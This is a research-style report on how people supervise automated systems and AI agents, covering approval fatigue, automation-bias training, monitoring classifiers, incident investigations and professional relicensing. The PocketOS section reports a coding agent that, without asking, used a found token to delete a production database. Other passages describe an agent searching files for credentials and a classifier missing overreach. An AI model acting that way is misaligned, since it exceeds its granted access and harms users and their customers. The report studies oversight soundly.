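A lecture on AI's limits may leave the same gap. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes second-year medical students who heard such a lecture and then used a chatbot to work through diagnoses. They still did not reliably tell whether the chatbot was helping or misleading them. The study had no group that skipped the lecture, so the effect of the teaching is again unknown.

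TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?* reports two experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau in which people classified images with AI advice that got worse over time. Explicitly encouraging distrust did not improve their performance and tended to reduce it. Along with the Estonian result, this is a reason to measure false alarms in any test of a training course.

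### Letting trainees see the system fail

Another approach is to let trainees experience a system's errors during practice. Bahner, Hueper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, compared this with a warning alone. Their 24 participants ran a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. They could check its diagnoses against readings from the plant. The researchers warned both groups that the aid might make mistakes, but only one group encountered some wrong diagnoses during training.

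People who had experienced the failures later looked up more of the information they needed to verify the aid's diagnoses. Participants in general still checked too little, and those who followed a false diagnosis tended to have checked the least. The experiment was too small to settle whether experiencing failures also stops people from acting on a false diagnosis.

Training is more useful when it makes people check more than when it makes them more suspicious. A pupil who distrusts ChatGPT but can't test its answers can only reject more of them, good and bad. An operator who looks up the plant's readings gets new evidence that can separate a false diagnosis from a true one. A clerk in the invoice office can do the same by opening the goods receipt. Checking takes time, but it can raise the hit rate without raising the false-alarm rate.

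Seeing a system fail probably matters because people learn how much to trust it from how it behaves with them. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found more automation-bias errors when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. A trainee who practises only on the agent's successes may learn that checking is a waste of time. Feedback on real mistakes may have a similar effect to planned failures. The programmers fixed more silent defects after seeing their first results, though that study had no comparison group without feedback.

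The evidence on whether this kind of training helps with unfamiliar failures is discouraging. In *Experience of automation failures in training*, Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell (2016) trained 45 people for three and a half hours on a similar simulated plant. One group practised with automation that never failed, a second with automation that detected faults but misdiagnosed them, and a third with automation that sometimes missed faults. A week later, all three groups faced both kinds of failure.

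People who had practised with faults the system missed showed very strong automation bias when it gave a wrong diagnosis. They had learned that the system could miss faults, which did not prepare them to doubt its diagnoses. The training also produced different levels of trust in the three groups, but these differences disappeared during the test.

For the clerk, a missed fault is like an invoice that the agent never entered, and a misdiagnosis is like one that it matched to the wrong supplier. Practice in finding missing invoices may not help the clerk find mismatched ones. Exposing trainees to failures is therefore most promising for errors that the employer already knows about and can reproduce in training. It offers less protection against new kinds of error introduced by an update.

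Neither experiment involved a language model, and the drafts a clerk reviews are very different from a control panel. Employers most need a comparison in which one group of clerks takes a general AI course and another spends the same number of hours practicing on the agent's real errors, with feedback. Both groups would then review ordinary work in which few entries were wrong.

| Study | Comparison | Outcome | What it supports |
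|---|---|---|---|
| Lahore trial of faulty advice | Trained doctors with error-free or partly faulty advice | 14.0 points lower with faulty advice | Trained doctors remain vulnerable; effect of training unknown |
| Lahore trial of access to a model | Trained doctors with or without a language model | 27.5 points higher with the model | Access helped these doctors; effect of training unknown |
| Qazi and colleagues | Trained doctors with or without nudges | 7.6 points higher with nudges | Cues on the screen can add to training |
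| Kahn and colleagues | West Point cadets and the general public | Cadets followed wrong advice less, but accepted correct advice no more readily | A difference between groups, with no clear cause |
| Puppart and Aru | AI-literacy text or brief introduction, assigned at random | No clear fall in reliance on wrong advice; more rejection of correct advice | A short text can increase distrust without improving detection |
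| Clerc and colleagues | Workshop or none, assigned by school class | Fewer poor prompts accepted, more follow-up questions, slightly better marks | Practical teaching may change habits in the short term |
| Koyuturk and colleagues | Two kinds of prompting training, assigned at random | No difference in final accuracy; less exact copying of users' errors by the model | Better questioning may not produce better decisions |
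| TRR 318 | Encouraging or not encouraging distrust of AI advice | No improvement, and a tendency towards worse performance | General suspicion is a poor aim for training |
| Bahner, Hueper and Manzey | Warning alone or warning plus experience of failures | More checking after experience of failures | Practice with failures is better than a warning at making people check |
| Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell | Practice with no failures, missed faults or wrong diagnoses | Strong automation bias towards wrong diagnoses after practice with missed faults | Practice with one kind of failure may not help with another |

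## What happens in real workplaces

Supervisors at work spend months with the same agent, on tasks whose results matter to them. Companies that make agents can count every approval prompt and answer, and their records show that people approve almost everything, but not how many of those approvals were mistakes. Field studies and accident investigations give some evidence on that, most of it from programming.

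### How often users approve

Most of the public figures come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and concern Claude Code, its agent for programmers. Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked permission before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%. Users rejected plans much more often, turning down 39% of Claude Code's proposals for how to carry out a task.

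Anthropic suspects that many users click through approval prompts by reflex. The prompts can require a programmer to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work. Mitchell and colleagues warned about this approval fatigue.

Many users had also arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without asking. About 62% had used a mode that bypasses permission checks or had clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in the bypass mode. The 97% covers only the prompts that people still saw, so someone who has turned them all off approves everything in advance without affecting the figure.

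### What a high approval rate can mean

Suppose an invoice agent asks for permission 1,000 times and the clerk refuses 30 times, which is an approval rate of 97%. If p is the share of proposed actions that are wrong, H the clerk's hit rate and FA the false-alarm rate, then

approval rate = (1 − p) × (1 − FA) + p × (1 − H)

One published figure cannot settle three unknowns. All four clerks in this table approve 970 of 1,000 actions.

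| | Wrong actions proposed | Wrong actions refused | Correct actions refused | Wrong actions approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly good agent, careful clerk | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Fairly good agent, clerk who refuses at random | 30 | 1 | 29 | 29 |
| Excellent agent, clerk who refuses at random | 1 | 0 | 30 | 1 |
| Poor agent, clerk who catches a quarter of its errors | 100 | 25 | 5 | 75 |

To tell these clerks apart, an employer needs to know which actions were really wrong. An expert could recheck a random sample of approved and refused actions without seeing what the clerk had decided. The sample has to be large, because if one approved action in 100 is wrong, rechecking 300 will find only about three errors. Taking more of the sample from risky actions, such as payments to new suppliers, finds more errors for the same amount of rechecking.

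Other evidence is easier to collect but less conclusive. The software could record how long each prompt stayed on the screen and whether the clerk opened the invoice. A clerk who refuses risky actions much more often than routine ones is probably reading the prompts. The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that programmers read them, although they may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach.

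A more direct method is to plant an action known to be wrong. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on code in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Of the 1,053, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

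Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which a separate AI model checks each action and blocks those it judges dangerous. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands it let through, so people this inattentive would have added little as a second check.

The testers were not protecting their own work. Anthropic published the result to support a change to its product and did not report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so nobody can calculate their d′. Even so, a catch rate this low makes it hard to interpret a 97% approval rate as a sign of careful review.

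Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. A model graded the harm. The sample included only sessions that Anthropic's safety software had already flagged, so the rates across all sessions could be far lower. Users chose their own mode, so the gap may partly reflect different people doing different work.

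Auto mode has since become the default for most individual and small-team users. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. This leaves people with the cases the machine cannot handle, as Bainbridge warned. In an earlier Anthropic test, auto mode also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic called auto mode arguably a step backwards for anyone who checks every action carefully, and recommended that people keep reviewing high-stakes infrastructure changes themselves.

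### How supervision changes with experience

Experienced users manually approve fewer of an agent's actions and interrupt it more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with about 750 sessions. New users interrupted about 5% of turns, and experienced users about 9%. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes or asks something, or when the user interrupts.

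Anthropic's explanation is that people move from approving each step to monitoring the agent. New users rarely need to interrupt because they approve every command, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This explanation fits the figures, and the shift would be a reasonable way to use limited attention.

Other explanations fit these findings too. People who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to keep using it, and they may have trusted it from the start. An agent that doesn't stop for approval also gets more done in each turn, which leaves more to interrupt. Users also interrupt for reasons other than catching an error. In a sample of 500,000, users stepped in to supply missing technical context or corrections 32% of the time. In 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in others the user had enough help to carry on alone.

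Anthropic's figures for businesses that build their own agents on its models suggest that people are less involved in harder tasks. Some form of human involvement was visible for 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Claude Code makes up for some of this by asking for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also asks more often than users interrupt it. These questions help only when the agent recognises its uncertainty, so an invoice agent that is wrongly sure it has the right supplier will not ask the clerk.

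A model also did the classifying in this study. Anthropic could not read the underlying conversations, for privacy reasons, and could not see checks that took place elsewhere. A company that looks only at its own logs has a similar problem. The log records that a clerk stopped the agent at 10:42, but someone has to examine the invoice to find out whether the clerk was right.

### Careful with code, less careful with actions

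People who thoroughly check an agent's finished work may still approve its actions along the way without looking closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about both habits in August and September 2026 for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share among other developers was 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

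The two checks protect against different harms. An agent can read a password file or delete data without leaving a trace in the finished code. Similarly, the clerk could check every ledger entry and not notice that the agent had emailed a supplier's bank details to the wrong address.

Developers who knew about the dangers reported less careful review. Of those aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such awareness. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more actions. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported approving more actions without close review, for six of the seven types of action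 in the survey.

The survey gives employers a reason to doubt that training made up of frightening stories will change what people do at the approval prompt, though it cannot show that awareness causes carelessness. Inspecting diffs, which are line-by-line listings of what changed, looked more promising. Developers who did this were less likely to approve four sensitive types of action without close review. These included reading secret files and running destructive commands. A diff gives people something definite to examine, and Wu and colleagues suggest that agents should offer a similar preview of what an action will change.

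The autonomy an agent received depended more on the developer than on the task. Differences between developers explained 28% of the variation in autonomy, while differences between activities such as testing and planning explained 2%. Developers who granted more autonomy did not compensate with extra safeguards. In an accounts office, the same pattern would make an agent's payment limits depend on which clerk was on duty.

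Although 83% of the developers said agents reduced their workload, 63% found at least half of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. Half said they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. These developers knew enough to object but lacked the time, which more training would not give them.

Self-reports are weak evidence of how closely people supervise agents. About 57% of the developers surveyed said they watched their agents' output and stepped in when needed, but the developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues rarely monitored theirs. Some people may count an occasional glance as watching. Approving a familiar, harmless action without close review can also be sensible, and the survey did not measure how many approvals turned out to be wrong. Only 20% of the developers logged or audited their agents' actions,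 so most could not easily have checked whether their approvals were wrong.

### Who caught the errors in an X-ray laboratory

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions, totalling more than 50 hours, at a national X-ray facility in New York State. A single scientist directed a team of AI agents to map how tiny rods pack together in a film. A lead agent passed work to specialised agents, which ran the instrument, analysed the data, chose the next measurement and drew the plots. The researchers kept every message and later used AI models to trace who had introduced, caught and fixed each error.

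| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors that someone caught | 87 | 162 | 143 |
| Caught by the scientist | 17 (20%) | 14 (9%) | 26 (18%) |
| Caught by the lead agent | 41 (47%) | 66 (41%) | 69 (48%) |
| Caught by the specialised agents | 29 (33%) | 82 (51%) | 48 (34%) |
| Introduced by the scientist | 5 (6%) | 9 (6%) | 7 (5%) |

Many of the errors the agents caught were in their own earlier statements. If we exclude errors that participants caught in their own work, the scientist's share of catches across the three sessions rises from 15% to 21%.

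The type of error matters more than the share. Agents mostly found problems in code and logs, while the scientist often found them by looking at plots. In the third session, the scientist had set the smallest distance between measurements to 0.01 mm, and the lead agent had confirmed the setting. But the points on the plot still lay on a 0.05 mm grid because the setting had never taken effect. An agent then corrected the program. The scientist also noticed that the measurements had drifted towards the wrong structure of the two, and that the software had fitted directions to data with no valid peak.

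Each of these catches depended on knowing what a sensible result would look like. A clerk uses the same kind of knowledge to notice that a supplier that normally bills €400 a month appears in the ledger with €4,000. The scientist rarely had to fix anything, since the agents could do that once someone had pointed out the problem. The lead agent also once caught a mistake by the scientist, who had given a value that was wrong by a factor of ten.

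The counts leave out errors that nobody noticed, so they can't show what share of errors were caught. A session with more catches may have had a more alert team or simply more mistakes. At least about a third of the corrections concerned a mistaken statement that required no repair. All three sessions involved the same scientist, who could follow the physics. Someone with less knowledge might have found nothing odd in the same plots.

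### Child-welfare staff who resisted wrong scores

A technical fault at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, produced better evidence that supervision can work. The hotline's staff decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect the county should investigate. Since 2016 a computer model has shown them a score from 1 to 20 for the family's long-term risk of further involvement with child-welfare services. For some time after the launch, the fault fed the model wrong data, and the staff saw scores that were too high or too low.

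De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later calculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the staff's decisions. The staff had changed their decisions after the tool arrived, so they were paying attention to it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong than when it was right. This held even for the highest scores, where not investigating required a supervisor's approval.

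The study avoids two weaknesses of most evidence on oversight, because the staff were doing their real jobs, unaware of the fault, and the researchers could compare their decisions with the recalculated scores. But those scores only estimate risk and cannot show whether a particular child was in danger. The staff also did not reject every wrong score.

Several features of the job probably helped. The staff heard the caller's allegations, which the model did not use, and could look up the family's records themselves. They had made these decisions before the model existed, and they usually made the final decision. They had what Sterz and colleagues call causal power and epistemic access. A clerk who can phone a supplier and open the purchase order is in a similar position.

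The study did not test whether training made the difference. It supports giving supervisors information from a source other than the system they are checking.

### The death in Tempe

Accident reports make supervision look worse, partly because they tend to leave out the cases where it worked. If a clerk stops a false payment, nobody writes a report. Anthropic did publish three dangerous actions that auto mode had blocked inside the company, including an attempt to post an internal report on a public website, but it was announcing a product that blocks such actions. Incident reports can show how supervision failed in a particular case, but not how often it fails.

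The US National Transportation Safety Board published the most thorough investigation, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, in 2019. On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An employee sat behind the wheel to watch the system and take over if necessary.

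The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. The design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, the software detected the danger but delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do to prevent needless emergency stops. The warning sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact.

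The operator had been streaming a television programme on a phone. She had looked away from the road for about a third of the trip and looked up about a second before the crash. The Board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

It also found that Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and lack of measures against complacency had contributed to the crash. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one the autumn before. It had cameras pointing at the operators but rarely checked the recordings. It had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

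More training on the rules would probably have done little to save Herzberg, because the operator had completed Uber's training and company rules already banned phones while driving. Practice with the system's failures might have helped more, by teaching operators that the system could detect a person and still give no useful warning. But the job required one person to watch a car drive itself round familiar streets at night, and vigilance research suggests that attention fails under such conditions even in people who know the risks. After the crash, Uber introduced three safeguards that would each have protected Herzberg without relying on one person's concentration: a second operator, a camera that raised an alarm when the operator looked down, and working emergency brakes.

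Responsibility was less evenly shared in court. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and in 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The case fits Green's warning that oversight can shift blame onto the person assigned to watch, although the operator's own conduct was also a serious failure.

### The deleted database at PocketOS

In late April 2026, a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and tracking vehicles. Even an attentive supervisor would have had nothing to approve. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the database was on the servers of the hosting company Railway. The published accounts come mainly from the two companies involved, each with a reputation to protect, and there has been no independent investigation like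 the one in Tempe.

According to Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when its login details failed to match. Without asking anyone, it found a token (a stored code that works like a password) on the user's computer and used it to tell Railway to delete a storage volume. The volume held the live data of PocketOS's customers. The deletion took nine seconds, and the disruption lasted about 30 hours.

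In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS's founder, Crane, states that the company had created the token to manage internet domains. The token nevertheless gave access to everything in the company's Railway account. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, confirms that the token had the widest access possible. Railway offered narrower tokens, but its setup process did not make clear which one to choose.

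Railway's website gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API, the interface through which programs send commands, deleted the volume immediately, without asking for confirmation. The deletion also hid the backups, and Crane initially believed that the newest one PocketOS could recover was three months old. Railway later restored all the data from disaster-recovery copies it keeps elsewhere.

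Crane also published a written explanation from the agent and presented it as a confession. The agent wrote that it had guessed and that nobody had asked it to delete anything. An agent's explanation of its own actions is weak evidence of the cause, but Railway's account, which includes the command itself, supports the same basic story.

The two cases failed in different places.

| Possible failure | Tempe, 2018 | PocketOS, 2026 |
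|---|---|---|
| Training | Operator trained and aware of the phone ban; complacency poorly addressed | A token with full access where a narrow one would have done; the setup process gave little guidance |
| Attention | Operator watching a phone | Probably irrelevant, since the deletion took seconds and needed no approval |
| Staffing | One operator instead of two, with little checking | No evidence that it mattered |
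| Permissions | Car allowed to drive on public roads with its maker's emergency braking off | Token opened the whole account, and the agent could read it |
| System design | Lost track of the pedestrian, delayed braking, warned too late | Immediate deletion, no confirmation, backups hidden |

A person better at spotting errors could hardly have saved the database, because the data would have been gone before anyone could read the command and understand which volume it named. Training could have helped earlier, when someone created the token and left it where the agent could find it. Anthropic's log of incidents among its own staff includes an agent that searched files for other credentials after a login error. An employee who knew that agents can do this would have had a good reason to remove stored tokens before starting the agent.

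Even that would have depended on one person remembering to do it. Abdelwahab reports that Railway has now extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through its API, so if another agent makes the same mistake, its supervisor will have time to notice and undo it.

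## Skill loss and relicensing in professions that supervise automation

A delay before an irreversible action helps only if the supervisor still knows the work well enough to recognise a mistake. Aviation, nuclear power and airport security have dealt with this problem for decades, because their staff also watch for events that rarely happen. These industries keep testing people long after they qualify, and stop them working if they fail. The rules are detailed, but there is limited evidence that they preserve skill.

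### Airline pilots

A pilot needs a type rating to fly a large airliner. The rating is added to the pilot's licence and covers one model of aircraft or a group of very similar ones. Someone who has flown Boeing 737s for 20 years must train and pass a test on the Airbus A320 before flying passengers in one.

According to LegalFix's *Proficiency checks*, which reproduces the US regulation, an airline captain must have passed a check within the past 12 months in the type of aircraft they will fly. Within the past six months, they must also have passed a check or completed an approved simulator course. An inspector from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or an FAA-approved check pilot conducts the check, which includes emergencies such as an engine failure on take-off. The examiner can give extra training during the check, but a captain who still cannot perform a manoeuvre may not fly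 for the airline until they pass. Many large airlines follow an FAA-approved alternative programme with its own schedule.

A separate US federal rule, eCFR's *Pilot qualification*, bars pilots from airline duty unless they have made at least three take-offs and landings in the type of aircraft they will fly within the previous 90 days. A pilot who passes a check in January and then takes four months' leave must make up the missing practice before returning, even though the check is still valid.

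The autopilot flies most of a typical airline journey, so pilots have to practise hand flying deliberately. US airlines' simulator training must include hand-flown departures and arrivals, stall recovery and flight with unreliable airspeed readings. Since 2013 the FAA has encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights when conditions are suitable. An accounts clerk who supervises an AI agent could practise in a similar way by occasionally matching a batch of invoices with the agent switched off.

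### Reactor operators

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the people who operate a reactor's controls. Under eCFR's *Subpart F—Licenses*, the licence covers only the plant and controls it names. It expires after six years, or earlier if the operator leaves that employer.

Throughout those six years, operators take consecutive requalification programmes, each lasting no more than 24 months. They must pass an operating test every year and, according to the NRC, a comprehensive written examination every two years. The written examination covers subjects such as reactor theory and emergency procedures, while the operating test requires them to show they can carry out the necessary actions. The employer normally gives both under an NRC-approved programme, but the NRC can examine operators itself.

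The regulation sets a standard list of 27 operations and failures for operators to practise, although the NRC can approve a different programme based on a systematic analysis of the job. Operators practise 12 of them every year, including start-up, shutdown, loss of coolant and loss of electrical power. They practise the other 15 every two years, including a control rod that will not move and a fault in an automatic control system. Few operators would encounter all of these at work, so they can use a simulator for any they do not perform at the plant.

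To stay active, an operator must pass tests and work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under another operator's direction before resuming normal duties. Those hours include a full tour of the plant and the shift handover procedures, so the returning operator learns what has changed as well as refreshing old skills.

After an operator fails a requalification test, the NRC may require more training and proof that the operator has completed it before they return. Newer rules for plants licensed under a separate framework are stricter. eCFR's *Training, examination, and proficiency program* requires the employer to remove anyone who fails or misses the exam held every two years from licensed duties until they have completed any necessary retraining and passed a retake.

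Until March 1994, the NRC required each operator to pass a written examination and operating test, both run by the NRC itself, during the six-year licence (Federal Register, 1994). The following year, NRC's *Information Notice No. 95-24* (1995) alerted plants to deficiencies and weaknesses that its inspectors had found while checking requalification programmes. The notice does not show that dropping the requirement caused these weaknesses, but it does show why a regulator might want to inspect an employer's tests. A company that examines its own clerks has a reason to be lenient, because failing one may leave nobody to supervise the agent.

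### Airport X-ray screeners

Airport screeners get much of their testing while they work. Threat image projection software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. The screener does not know which images contain fictional threats. After the screener responds, or fails to, the software reveals the inserted picture and records a hit or a miss.

In the European Union, Implementing Regulation 2015/1998 requires screeners who operate X-ray equipment to renew their certification at least every three years. They take a standardised test in recognising threats in images, and an assessor evaluates their performance at work. Between renewals, they need at least six hours of image training and testing every six months. Projected threat images can replace those hours if the library holds at least 6,000 images and the screener spends at least a third of their working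 time on equipment that projects them. Screeners who do not complete the renewal within a reasonable time, normally three months at most, lose the right to do the job.

US law requires an annual evaluation of each airport security screener and separate operational tests, in which a tester might try to carry a prohibited object through a checkpoint. A screener who fails an operational test may not perform the task it tested again until they complete remedial training.

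### One person and several vehicles

A clerk who supervises six invoice agents has a job more like that of someone who remotely supervises drones or driverless cars. Regulators have not settled on a single way to qualify these remote supervisors.

The basic US rule for small commercial drones, Part 107, forbids one person to pilot more than one drone at a time unless the FAA grants a waiver. Pilots must pass a written knowledge test, but not a flying test, and take an online refresher course every 24 months. In August 2025 the FAA proposed making companies responsible for highly automated fleets of drones that fly out of their operators' sight. The individuals supervising these fleets would not need an FAA pilot's certificate.

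Germany's 2021 law on driverless vehicles requires a human "technical supervisor" who can switch a vehicle off remotely or approve a manoeuvre it proposes. The supervisor does not have to watch each vehicle continuously, because the vehicle must be able to bring itself to a safe state. A 2022 ordinance under the law required supervisors to have a technical qualification and training on the vehicle. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for the licensing of companies that operate vehicles with nobody in charge on board.

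The German requirement directly addresses the waiting times that limit how many machines one person can handle, as in Cummings and Mitchell's drone experiment. A vehicle that can stop safely does less harm while it waits for a person to respond. A payment agent would need a similar default, such as holding the payment until someone answers its question.

| Job and place | Examiner | What the test covers | How often | After a failure |
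|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline captain, US | FAA inspector or approved check pilot | Normal and emergency manoeuvres in one type of aircraft | Every 12 months, plus a check or simulator course within six | No airline flying until the captain passes |
| Reactor operator, US | Usually the employer, under an NRC-approved programme | Theory, procedures and control actions at one plant | Operating test yearly, written examination every two years | More training; newer rules also require removal from duty and a retake |
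| X-ray screener, EU | Examiners working under national rules | Threat images and performance at work | At least every three years | Loss of the right to screen if the person does not complete renewal |
| Small-drone pilot, US | FAA-approved test centre | Written knowledge | Once, then an online refresher every 24 months | A wait of 14 days before retaking the initial test |

### Whether the methods preserve skill

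Commercial flying and nuclear power in the United States have good safety records, but those records cannot show that repeated testing is the reason. An airliner also has two pilots, collision warnings and air traffic control, and a reactor shuts itself down when certain readings leave their safe range. Everyone in these jobs takes the tests, so there is no untested group to compare them with. Airport screening's record is even less useful because so few passengers carry bombs.

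Research on skill decay, the loss of a trained skill over a period without use, gives more direct support for regular practice. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined results from 53 articles. People tested less than a day after training had lost about 0.1 standard deviations of performance. After more than a year without practice, the loss was 1.4 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a loss that large puts the average person below about 92% of people who have just finished training.

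Skill also faded more in mental tasks and those that demand accuracy than in physical tasks and those that demand speed. Checking an invoice against an order is a mental task that demands accuracy, so the clerk's skill may fade too. But many people in this research learned a task briefly and then stopped altogether, while a clerk may have 20 years' experience and still practises part of the job when reviewing an agent's work. How much that partial practice protects the skill probably depends on whether the clerk compares the documents or just glances at the agent's result.

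In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could mostly still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even when they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising instrument failures.

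Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these mental tasks. The study had only 16 pilots and did not randomly assign them to attentive or inattentive flying, so it cannot establish that wandering attention caused the worse performance. But it suggests that two people who supervise the same machine for the same number of hours can keep different amounts of skill.

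Hand-flying skills do fade without enough practice, however. In *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016), 126 airline pilots flew an approach by hand in a simulator. Short-haul pilots, who take off and land far more often, flew it better than long-haul pilots. The researchers concluded that day-to-day practice mattered more than the time since flight school. The groups may have differed in other ways, but the result supports recent-practice rules like those airlines follow. Neither pilot study tested whether checks every six months work better than yearly ones.

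There is some evidence that repeated image training improves airport screeners' detection of threats. *Investigating Training, Transfer and Viewpoint Effects* (Koller, Hardmeier and colleagues, 2008) found that screeners who regularly used an adaptive computer program became better at finding threats in test images, including threats they had not practised on but that looked similar to ones they had. One of the researchers had helped to develop the program, so an independent test would carry more weight.

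That experiment tested training at a computer, which is easier to evaluate than fictional threats in live work. Projected threats should also make targets seem less rare, which could reduce misses. Wolfe's bursts of frequent targets reduced misses but also increased false alarms. A rising score on projected images may therefore reflect greater suspicion as well as better detection.

### Colonoscopy without the AI

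The best-known evidence that using AI might weaken a skill comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI software can help by marking suspicious areas on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. They excluded each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the introduction to give the doctors time to get used to the software.

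The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years of experience. In examinations done without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 (28.4%) before AI was introduced and 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterward. The drop of 6.0 percentage points (plausible range 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

The comparison was observational, so something other than lost skill may explain the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those that used AI. Different patients or a busier schedule could have lowered detection. Detection rates also varied widely among the four centres, and those with the highest initial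 rates fell furthest. Unusually high rates tend to fall back towards the average even when nobody's skill has changed.

Doctors found an adenoma in 25.3% of the examinations with AI, a higher share than in unaided examinations from the same period but lower than in unaided examinations before AI was introduced. After adjustment, the gap from the earlier examinations was small enough to be chance. It's also possible that the doctors had become less watchful and the software made up only part of the loss, or that the later patients had fewer growths to find in a way the adjustment missed.

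If using AI makes doctors worse at working without it, a trial that compares their performance with and without AI will exaggerate its benefit. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this may explain part of the gain in earlier randomised trials. An employer could make the same mistake by comparing clerks' performance with an agent to their performance on a day when the agent is down.

The lost detections may also have been among the less dangerous growths. The average number of advanced adenomas, which carry a higher risk of cancer, was almost unchanged at 0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after, but these growths were too rare for the comparison to be conclusive.

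A Norwegian trial did not find the same loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies as they worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial measured how many examinations found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. A polyp is any growth on the bowel lining, so this measure is broader than the Polish one, but it excludes growths under 5 mm.

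| Examinations with a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Experienced doctors changed little. Inexperienced doctors found more polyps while the software was on, but their adjusted rate in the final phase was about the same as in the first. The software appeared to have no lasting effect on their skill. However, three of the seven performed 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase, and inexperienced doctors usually improve over two years, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

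The result for experienced doctors does not rule out a modest loss of skill either. Pedersen and colleagues estimated the odds of finding a polyp after AI at 0.93 times the odds before it, with a plausible range of 0.76 to 1.12. From a starting rate of 28.3%, that range is equivalent to a change between a fall of about five percentage points and a rise of about two.

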